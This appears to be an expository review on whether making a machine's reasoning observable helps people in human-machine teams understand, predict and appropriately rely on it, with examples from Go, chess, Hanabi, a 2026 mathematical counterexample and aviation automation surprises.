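# Whether Observable Machine Reasoning Improves Human Understanding in Human-Machine Teams

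## What does it mean to see a machine's reasoning, and what counts as understanding it?

A human-machine team is a group of at least one person and at least one machine whose actions depend on each other and serve a common goal. Examples include a pilot with an autonomous wingman, a rescue crew with a semi-autonomous robot, and a programmer who hands work to a coding agent and builds on the result. People in such teams often do not understand why the machine did what it just did. A common proposal is to let them see its reasoning, which can mean its goals, decision rule, predictions, or the text it generates before it answers.

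Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, write in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that the intelligent machine in a team "produces complex behaviours humans cannot rationalise". They call "an observable reasoning process based on its external behaviours" an important step towards understanding the machine. This claim is best read as a hypothesis, because the paper is conceptual, reports no experiment, and spends only a couple of sentences on the idea before concluding that machines cannot truly share awareness with people at all.

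The hypothesis is also vague about both "reasoning" and "understanding". The phrase "based on its external behaviours" could describe reasoning that an onlooker infers from what the machine does, whereas much of explainable AI, the research field that Humr and colleagues connect with this concern, tries to show something about how the machine reached its output. "Understanding" could mean that the person feels less puzzled, can predict the machine, or makes better decisions with it, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

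### What a team needs from its machine

A person can use a machine without being on a team with it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots that work with people, attributes the difference to interdependence, meaning that what each party does depends on what the other does over a sustained series of actions. Some dependencies are hard, such as a cargo car's need for an engine to move it. Others are soft, meaning that either party could carry on alone but both do better with a warning, a progress report or an offer of help. Johnson and colleagues report that, in their experience, handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones. Visible reasoning mostly serves soft dependencies, since an operator can usually keep working without it.

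From interdependence Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements for a team member, human or machine:

- Observability: it makes the relevant parts of its status visible to its partners, along with what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. The partners also have to be able to read these signals.
- Predictability: its actions are regular enough that others can rely on them when they plan their own.
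- Directability: it can influence what its partners do, and they can influence what it does. Orders count, and so do suggestions and warnings.

They find all three missing in an earlier field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out its commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They puzzled over why it had made certain decisions. They also had no way to exert authority when only the robot could perform an action.

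Papers differ on how to separate observability from predictability. An earlier statement of the idea, *How to make automated systems team players*, names only observability and directability, and treats seeing what the machine will do next as part of observability. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) groups observability of progress and predictability of plans under transparency, the human-factors word for designing automation so that its operator can see what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. There is good reason to separate the two, since someone can watch everything a machine does without knowing what it will do next, and most people can predict what a lift will do without seeing its workings. Showing a machine's reasoning improves observability directly. People show it largely in the hope of making the machine more predictable, but it may not have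 that effect.

Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They advise designers to provide enough observability to support the particular dependencies in the task.

### What a machine can show

When a search drone leaves its planned route and turns towards a ridge, its operator can see the turn, which is part of the drone's behaviour. An observer who sees enough of this behaviour may work out the drone's habits without further help.

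A richer display could add intermediate states, such as the remaining battery, the current waypoint, and a map with the drone's estimate of how likely each square is to contain a missing person. These values feed into the decision, but the operator still has to work out how they led to the turn.

The display could also show reasoning that the drone produces before it decides, such as scores for three routes and the rule for choosing among them. The equivalent in a language model is the reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text the model generates before its final answer. Some products instead show a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewrite of the trace.

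Finally, the operator could ask afterwards why the drone turned, and software could compose a post-hoc explanation, such as a sentence about a heat source on the ridge. The explanation might be accurate, but nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that produced the turn. Reasoning shown before the turn has no such guarantee either. Researchers have to test whether displayed reasoning reflects what actually caused the output, a property called faithfulness.

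Timing also affects what the human partner can do with an explanation. If the route comparison appears before the turn, the operator can veto the turn, but an explanation afterward can only help with the next one. Advisory systems fall between these cases. The machine has already produced its recommendation, but the person has yet to decide, so even a post-hoc explanation arrives in time to be useful.

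Experiments on advisory systems also need to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the recommendation it accompanies. A person who sees both may do better simply because of the recommendation, and comparing "no aid" with "aid with explanation" cannot rule this out. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects by revealing information in stages within a single decision.

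In theory, explanations should add nothing for an ideal decision-maker. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) models such a person, who sees the case, has their own judgement and knows the machine's recommendation. An explanation derived from the case and the recommendation gives them no new information, so it cannot change what they do. It might still help real people use the information they already have. But the argument suggests expecting larger gains from information that would be new even to an ideal decision-maker, such as a drone's next waypoint or a reading from a sensor that the operator cannot otherwise access.

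### What could count as understanding

Felt understanding is a person's report that the machine makes sense to them. It is easy to collect, usually with a rating scale. Tested understanding is what the person can demonstrate by predicting the machine's next action, finding its errors or answering questions about its rules.

An example from *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), shows how a user can feel entirely at home with a coding agent and still predict its behavior wrongly. Programmers list certain files in a file called .gitignore to keep them out of a shared code repository. A user might believe that the agent cannot read the listed files, and might therefore let it send sensitive data to an outside company. Asking the user whether the agent will open one of those files would expose this serious error in their mental model,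 the working picture from which they predict what the agent will do.

Sanchez and colleagues point out that results from tests of mental models are hard to compare because researchers elicit the models through interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawings and card sorting, each with its own assumptions about what a mental model is. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) adds that researchers had not validated most measures of how well users understand an AI system in experiments with people.

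Calibrated reliance means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong. Both differ from trust, which is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes how trust and reliance can differ. One person may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice, while another may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. The review covers 22 experiments that used objective data to measure whether reliance was appropriate. It excludes several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of decision, none of which shows on its own whether people followed the right advice. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the review offers little evidence about experienced operators.

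Team performance, the score on the joint task, is a poor guide to understanding, although it is what most organisations ultimately care about. According to *How to make automated systems team players*, many joint systems perform adequately only because people are resourceful enough to work around uncommunicative machines. Such a team can get a respectable score while its human members understand very little about the machine.

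### Situation awareness and how to test it

Human-factors researchers have long tested for situation awareness, which is close to understanding. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition gives it three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) illustrates these levels with an air traffic controller, who perceives which aircraft are where, comprehends their intended courses and what the weather implies for them, and projects whether two of them will meet. A failure at any level can end in a near miss. A widely used model of transparency uses the same three levels to sort what a display should contain.

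The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures this by interrupting an operator who is working in a simulator. At a random moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks factual questions with known answers, some for each level. The screens must be blank so that the operator can't read the answers off them. The score is the share of correct answers. The practice questions in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) include one for perception, about which road user was in front (a bus, a pedestrian, a cyclist), and one for projection, about what situation would follow if the simulation resumed.

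Those questions are about the road, and a passenger could answer all of them correctly without knowing why the car brakes so late. A test of whether someone understands the machine needs questions about the machine. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) adapts SAGAT to do this, with three multiple-choice questions at each of three levels, the highest of which concerns the machine's future behaviour. Each question has two to four options, so someone guessing would get about a quarter to a half of them right, and nine questions measure any one person's understanding only roughly. It is also unclear how to ask about more abstract things. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* favours SAGAT-like tests but treats it as an open problem how to test whether someone understands a reward function, the numerical rule that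 specifies what a machine should pursue.

SAGAT also interrupts the task, which mostly limits it to simulators, and it needs new questions for every job. A rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the simulation running, tells the operator that a question is waiting and times the correct answers. Reviews disagree about which is better. Green and colleagues report that the two predict performance about equally well. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, finds SAGAT more sensitive and more predictive, but cautions that the evidence for its validity comes from a narrow set of reviews and may not be very independent. SAGAT is probably the best measure available, though the case for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

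Self-ratings look worse. The best-known scale asks operators after a mission to rate their own understanding and the demands on their attention. Green and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which these ratings did not predict scores on objective questions, and note that the scale is often criticized for mostly measuring workload. The meta-analysis is fairly direct evidence that how well people think they understand can differ from how well they score when tested, although it concerns understanding of a situation and may not apply exactly to understanding of a machine.

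People with better situation awareness tend to perform somewhat better. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash and colleagues, 2021) pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. On average, then, differences in awareness account for about 7% of the variation in performance. The paper concludes that interventions which improve awareness may not improve performance by a meaningful amount. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate and positive. The two papers may differ mostly in how they describe the association. Either way, evidence that a display improves people's test answers is not enough to show that it improves their work.

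### A worked example

Reliance and performance also do not always change together. In an invented example, an automated aid advises a person on 80 yes-or-no cases and is right in 50 of them. Without seeing the aid's reasoning, the person accepts 70% of both the right and the wrong advice. Designers then try two displays of the reasoning. With Display A, the person accepts 90% of both. With Display B, the person accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice.

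| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 50) | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 30) | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Correct decisions (of 80) | 44 | 48 | 63 |
| All advice accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 | 57 |

Both displays raised the score, but only Display B made the person better at telling right advice from wrong. Display A made them accept more advice of both kinds, which raised the score because the aid was right more often than not. If the person accepts the same share p of right and wrong advice, the number of correct decisions is 50p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 20p. This number rises with p whether or not the person understands the aid's reasoning, and it reaches 50 when they accept everything, slightly more than the 48 scored with Display A. If the aid had been right in only 30 of the 80 cases, Display A would have lowered the score from 36 to 32.

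The bottom row of the table shows that Display B barely changes the total amount of accepted advice, at 57 cases against 56, so a study that recorded only how often people followed the aid would find almost no effect. But a person who accepts 57 pieces of advice could score anywhere from 27 to 73, depending on which ones they accept. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with an example in which people follow the advice exactly as often as it is right, yet their accuracy can range from 33.3% to 100%.

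The table does not separate advice that changed a person's answer from advice that matched what they would have chosen anyway, but real experiments should. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from a case where person and machine agreed from the start. A cleaner method is to record the person's own answer before they see the advice and look only at disagreements. Experimenters can then measure how often people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong, and how often they switch from a wrong answer when the advice is right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates acceptance this way where the data allow it, with separate rates for right and wrong advice.

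Guo and colleagues similarly define reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine's recommendation when it differs from their own. They attribute part of the shortfall from ideal performance to following the machine too often or too rarely overall, and the rest, which they call discrimination loss, to following it in the wrong cases. The two problems have different remedies. People who misjudge how often the machine is right may only need to be told its track record. People who know the track record but still follow the wrong advice may need stronger incentives, a procedure that makes them stop and think, or a better display.

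## Why do capable machines act in ways their human partners cannot make sense of?

A capable machine may puzzle its human partner because it has searched further ahead than the person can, or because it uses concepts the person lacks. It may have different information or a different goal. It may also follow conventions it learned in training that its partner doesn't know. These causes often overlap, but they call for different displays of the machine's reasoning, and for some of them it isn't obvious that any display would be enough.

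Most of the clear examples come from games. Researchers know a game's rules and scoring exactly, and they know what each player can see, so they can tell the causes apart much more easily than with a drone or a hospital system.

### Search beyond what people can follow

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, describes it as combining a search with two neural networks. The policy network, first trained on thousands of expert human games, proposes moves. The value network predicts who will win from a given position. The search uses both to compare possible continuations.

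AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose move 37, according to Google Arts & Culture. The blogger katbailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the search must have given the move a very high value to outweigh the very low estimate of human play. Onlookers saw the chosen move but not the comparison that produced it, which no person could have carried out at the board.

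AlphaGo already had two numbers that a display could have shown, the probability that a person would play the move and the search's estimate of how good it was. From these, an onlooker could have learned that the move was deliberate, but not why it was good. Showing the expected continuation would help more, but the reason for a move often lies in the alternatives that the search rejected, and there are far too many of those to show.

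### Concepts that people lack

Move 37 probably didn't come from search alone, because the value network's learned judgement of positions also influenced it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites the move as an example of knowledge that only the machine had. The paper separates three possible sources of superhuman skill: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Schut and colleagues looked for the last two in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games.

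Their method treats a concept as a direction in the network's internal representation of the board. For each concept, they used optimisation to find the sparsest direction that fitted a set of example positions or move sequences. They kept only directions that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that helped another AI agent once it had learned them from examples. They then picked positions that illustrated each remaining concept and gave them as puzzles to four grandmasters, three rated above 2700.

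Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each set had only four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, so the gains amount to five, three, two and one extra correct answers. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and a "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's move. The results are decent evidence that top players can learn something from the machine's calculations, but not a good measure of how much.

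One of the puzzles illustrates what players were missing. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could immediately chase it away, then retreated to a square the bishop could have reached directly. The grandmaster chose the direct route. AlphaZero's detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the cover around the black king, although it looks like a waste of time. In one critical line, White can then give up the queen a few moves later and still come out better, but would lose if the pawn had not moved. Players already know the trick of provoking a pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that the novelty may be in combining it with a queen sacrifice, which breaks the usual rule against trading a valuable piece for lesser ones. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained its point.

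In that case, showing the machine's reasoning did what its advocates hope for. But the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues speculate that familiar strategies still dominated their decisions. The grandmasters were some of the best players in the world and had time to study each position, so someone with only a few seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar idea will presumably do worse.

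### Different information

A machine's reasoning can be ordinary and still look strange to someone who can't see what it is responding to. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from driving. A driver who comes up behind a row of stopped cars may not see a pedestrian walking in front of them, but can work out that someone is probably there by assuming that the other drivers are sensible and have a better view.

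Bard and colleagues proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test of this kind of inference. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own. Together they build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, and can score at most 25 points. A player can spend a shared token to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank, but the team has too few tokens to describe every card.

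Experienced players get around the shortage of hint tokens with moves such as the "finesse". Suppose Ann tells Carla that one of Carla's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which the team can't play until someone has played the red 1, but Carla will probably think she can play it now. Ben, whose turn comes before Carla's, can see her card, so the hint looks like a blunder to him. The only sensible explanation is that Ann can see a red 1 in Ben's hand and expects him to play it. If he does, Carla can play her 2, and the team will have played two cards using one hint token.

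Ben can solve this puzzle because he knows exactly what Ann can see and believes that she plays well. An operator often doesn't know what a machine can see or how well it performs, and could just as reasonably conclude that it has malfunctioned. These cases are the easiest for a display to help with, since it only has to show the missing fact. By Guo and colleagues' argument about ideal decision-makers, they are also the cases where a display should help most.

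### Objectives that differ from what the partner assumes

AlphaGo's value network predicts which side will win, regardless of the margin. A program that picks moves this way may give up points it does not need in exchange for a safer lead. Such a move looks like a mistake to someone counting territory.

The Hanabi programs that Bard and colleagues compared show how playing for a perfect score can differ from playing for a high average. FireFlower's creator designed the hand-written program to maximise its chance of scoring a perfect 25 points, rather than its average score. In three-player games with copies of itself, it got a perfect score 40.2% of the time and averaged 21.05 points. SmartBot, another hand-written program, averaged 23.12 points but got a perfect score only 13.8% of the time. A person who joined FireFlower believing that the team wanted a high average could easily mistake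 its choices for bad play. A single sentence stating the goal would correct this misunderstanding, but a step-by-step account of each move might not.

### Conventions learned from copies of itself

Training can also introduce a less obvious mismatch. Many game-playing agents learn through self-play, in which the same learning program controls all the players. In a cooperative game, self-play rewards an agent for scoring well with copies of itself, but not for scoring well with anyone else.

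The result is often a set of conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem when other solutions were possible. Driving on the left, for example, works very well among people who share the convention but is dangerous for anyone who doesn't.

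*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. When every lever is worth 1 point, they can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average. Reducing one lever's value to 0.9 gives the strangers a lever that both can identify.

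Say that each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. The expected payoff is then

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

If both players avoid the odd lever (q = 0), they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11. If both pull it (q = 1), they always match and earn 0.9. Every mixture in between earns less than 0.9.

Agents trained by self-play never settle on the 0.9 lever. During training, an agent and its copy can agree on any of the nine levers worth a full point, so they have no reason to accept 0.9. Which of the nine they choose depends on chance in the training run. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate runs, the agents failed to coordinate. An agent that always picks the sixth lever looks irrational to an outside observer, who could not work out the reason by thinking about the game.

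The calculation assumes that the nine levers have no labels or positions. Real people facing a numbered row might all choose the first lever, and Hu and colleagues did not test people on the game. They also proved only informally that their solution is the best available, according to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). That paper restates the problem as a search for the best algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels.

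The same thing happens in Hanabi, where the drop is much larger. Bard and colleagues took ten of their best separately trained agents, each of which scored at least 20 in two-player games with a copy of itself, and paired them with one another. Scores fell sharply, and some agents scored essentially zero with every unfamiliar partner. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the scores as close to zero, which is a bit stronger than the original wording. The scoring rule also makes the drop look larger, since Bard and colleagues gave no points to a team that lost all three lives, however many cards it had played.

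Hu and colleagues let such teams keep their points, but their standard agents still averaged only 2.52 with separately trained partners, compared with 23.97 with their own. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Hand-written programs can also fail with unfamiliar partners. When Bard and colleagues tried to pair SmartBot with their learning agents, SmartBot always crashed because the agents made moves that its code assumed no player would make.

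Self-play doesn't have to end this way. Bard and colleagues also trained a type of agent called Rainbow, which arrived at nearly the same strategy in every run, possibly because its memory of the game was too limited to support many elaborate codes. Hu and colleagues instead changed the training with a method called other-play, which shuffles the card colours differently for each player in every practice game, so that a private meaning for "blue" stops being useful. They also tested an auxiliary task in which agents learn to predict whether each card is playable.

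| Training of the Hanabi agents | Average score with own partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The auxiliary task alone reduced the gap slightly more than other-play alone, so shuffling the colours explains only part of the improvement. Some private codes also persisted despite the shuffling. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are arranged. Still, the two changes together removed most of the gap and barely worsened play between familiar partners.

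Researchers now run similar tests on language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a toy version of Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback that resembles the odd lever.

### Checking a result without understanding it

In all of these cases, the partner might at least hope to judge afterwards whether the machine was right. A mathematical result from 2026 shows that such a judgement can require very little understanding.

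The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps built from polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, two points that are very close together cannot land in the same place. The conjecture held that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first one everywhere. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he found with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

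In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) writes out the map and the short check that refutes the conjecture. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm with school algebra that the three points share an image. For example, the map's third component is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which at the second point equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

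The check does not explain why such a map exists. Tao writes that, presented this way, the example looks like a "massive miracle". For a map of this degree, one would expect to need 1,329 coefficients to vanish, with only 120 adjustable numbers in each of the three components. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, also complained about the lack of an explanation in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). He said that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

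Mathematicians soon found explanations. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits Andy Jiang with a geometric interpretation that appeared a day later, which he also found with AI. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. A small change to the inputs doesn't switch one factor for another, so nearby inputs never give the same output. Tao could verify one step by calculation but had no geometric explanation for it that fully satisfied him. Two days after Tao's post, David Speyer gave another explanation, which *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended to every higher dimension.

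Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that understanding something means making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. By that standard, van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, has come to understand Alpöge's map. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and found it "not at all clear" how anyone had arrived at the map, so he looked for a route that needed no AI. He started from a simple polynomial, made the simplest plausible choice at each step, and ended with the same map up to a rescaling of the coordinates.

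However, van den Essen's very good post-hoc explanation shows how someone could have found the map, which may not be how the model found it. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the forum user SonOfLilit reports that many people asked for the model's reasoning trace and that none was published. Mathematicians could do without the trace because they could check the answer and had weeks to study it. An operator whose drone has just turned towards a ridge usually cannot quickly check the decision and has very little time.

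### Is inscrutability a choice?

People outside the company cannot read how the model found its counterexample, partly because the record has not been released. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) extends this point into an objection to the idea that some machines cannot be understood. He argues that because people design software for a purpose and decide that it is fit for use, anyone can understand it through its goals and design, or through its inputs, outputs and consequences. When a system is opaque to the people it affects, he blames the power of those who control it. He grants that learned systems are hard to understand mechanistically, but holds that a company which deploys one without finding out what it does has chosen not to know. He also rejects complexity as an excuse, since aircraft are complex and still come with strong safety guarantees.

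The objection is strongest for mismatched objectives. Designers choose the score a system trains on and can tell its users what it is, although a learned system may end up pursuing something slightly different. Missing information is also mostly a design choice, since someone decides which sensor readings reach the operator, within the limits of what a busy person can take in.

Designers are also largely responsible for private conventions, as the effect of different training on Hanabi scores shows. They could instead publish the conventions, but that helps only if people can use them. Bard and colleagues judge that people could learn the unintuitive hint system of HatBot, a hand-written program, but that a related strategy requires too much bookkeeping for people to use in practice.

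The objection is weaker against deep search, because releasing the record of a search doesn't make it short. In August 2026 Anthropic published detailed transcripts, along with the model's own explanation, for a different result, in which Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The work took 31 million tokens of output, which would take a person roughly nine months to read full-time at ordinary speed.

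The objection that opacity is a choice is weakest when people lack the machine's concepts. DeepMind's researchers had full access to AlphaZero and every reason to want to understand it. No one was withholding its concepts, but the researchers still had to invent a method for extracting them and then test whether grandmasters could learn them. A company could choose not to use a system whose concepts it doesn't understand, but the alternative may be a weaker system.

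Kroll is also writing about governance, where a regulator can spend months on tests and documents. He doubts the value of explaining each action and warns that such explanations can turn into just-so stories. Knowing how a system behaves overall may well be enough for a regulator, but a teammate often has to decide what to do about a single action. Even with a sound validation report, Ben wouldn't know why Ann gave that hint.

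## What does unexplained behaviour do to trust and coordination?

People working with a machine they can't predict still have to decide repeatedly whether to go along with it. They can over-rely on it by accepting output that is wrong, or they can reject output that is right, which human-factors researchers call disuse. Even careful people can make either error. If they can't tell good output from bad, they have only the machine's overall record to go on, which gives them no reason to treat one case differently from another.

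The payments in one experiment on human-AI teams show how extreme this policy can be. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid people 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and charged them 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Doing the work themselves earned nothing. If the machine is right with probability p, accepting earns money on average only when 4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8. With a machine that is right 85% of the time, a person who can't predict its errors should accept everything, including the 15% that is wrong. At 75%, they should reject everything, losing three right answers for every wrong one they avoid. Near that threshold, a small change in the machine's record, or in the person's impression of it, can switch them from accepting everything to rejecting everything.

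### Warranted trust

People can place high trust in a good machine for the wrong reasons. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) say that a person trusts a machine if they believe it will keep to some contract and accept being vulnerable if it doesn't. The contract might be to give correct answers, or not to discriminate by race. A machine is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it.

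Their example is a polished interface. A company with a large budget may build both a good interface and a good model, so polish and accuracy tend to go together. If a user trusts the model because of the polish, that trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, since the user would still trust it if its predictions got worse. This suggests measuring people's trust, making the machine worse or better, and then measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. But the test can miss excessive trust, because someone's trust could fall whenever the machine gets worse and still be far too high throughout.

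Distrust is likewise warranted if the machine's inability to keep the contract causes it. Someone who rejects a good move only because it looks strange has unwarranted distrust.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust comes from the reasoning itself. The person has to understand how the machine really reasons, and that reasoning has to match what they already regard as good reasoning. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for an expert task and still not know whether the branches are sensible. By this account, a chess beginner would not gain intrinsic trust in AlphaZero from even a perfectly faithful display of its reasoning, and would do better to look at its results.

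### Coordination as mutual prediction

Carrying a sofa downstairs with someone is harder to coordinate than accepting or rejecting advice, because each person has to act on a guess about what the other is about to do. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) says that people working together like this need interpredictability, meaning that each participant can predict the others' attitudes and actions. Interpredictability depends on common ground, the relevant knowledge and assumptions that the participants share.

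Klein, Woods and colleagues, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, turned this idea into requirements for machines. In paraphrase, a machine teammate should be able to:

1. commit to the joint activity and help to maintain common ground
2. model its partners' intentions and actions
3. be predictable to its partners, and predict them
4. take direction
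5. make its own status and intentions obvious
6. notice and interpret its partners' signals
7. negotiate goals
8. plan together with people and revise the plan with them
9. help to manage everyone's attention
10. keep down the cost of coordinating

Observable reasoning mainly addresses the challenge of making a machine's status and intentions clear to its teammates, and people hope it will also help teammates predict each other. It does not directly help the machine model people's intentions or interpret their signals. It can also make it harder to manage people's attention and limit the effort of coordination, since someone has to read the display. Klein and colleagues also warn that making a machine more capable can make it less predictable. If it keeps adapting to its operator, the operator may become reluctant to adapt to it.

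These problems persist with current AI agents. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, argue that access to the same files and plans does not give people and agents a shared basis for action, because a plan can stay in the repository after its significance has changed. They cite earlier work in which language models produced fewer of the acts that people use to establish understanding, and seemed to presume common ground instead. They also observe that explainable AI is often one-sided, since the person learns about the machine but the machine keeps no model of the person. Their framework draws on studies of two teams and their own working environment, which they describe as illustrative cases.

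### Automation surprises

Aviation researchers encountered the problem of prediction decades earlier. When airlines introduced automated flight control, Earl Wiener observed crews in the cockpit and found that they wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The field came to use the term "automation surprise" for cases where the crew expects one behaviour and the aircraft does something else, or does nothing. One cause is a faulty mental model, so Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, ran experiments on pilots' mental models of the flight management system and also studied their experience of using it in operation.

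A surprise can be fatal even when the automation works as designed. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, because the altitude set in the system was above the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it stopped controlling the speed. The pilot thought it would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The speed fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103, and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

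The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to the crew's handling of the approach and poor monitoring of airspeed. It also found that the automation's complexity, and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and the airline's training, contributed to the accident. The cockpit display showed "HOLD" the whole time, so the machine's state was observable, but the pilot did not know what it implied for the speed.

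### Playing Hanabi with machines

Learned agents can play Hanabi extremely well with copies of themselves and still be poor partners for people. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for two-player games. Agents that averaged about 24 points with copies of themselves scored much lower with people. One averaged 9.2, and another, trained with other-play to avoid private colour codes, averaged 15.8. The test conditions varied, but the drops are too large for that to matter much.

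Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 29 adults. Each played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, the hand-written program, without knowing which was which. The researchers looked at both the scores and the questionnaires that participants filled in after each game and again at the end.

The scores did not differ detectably between the agents, although 29 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. But when participants compared the two agents directly, they clearly preferred SmartBot. They said they trusted it more, understood it better, felt better understood by it and thought it was the better player. They were split only on mental workload, and some comments suggest that playing with the other-play agent was easy because people had given up on working with it.

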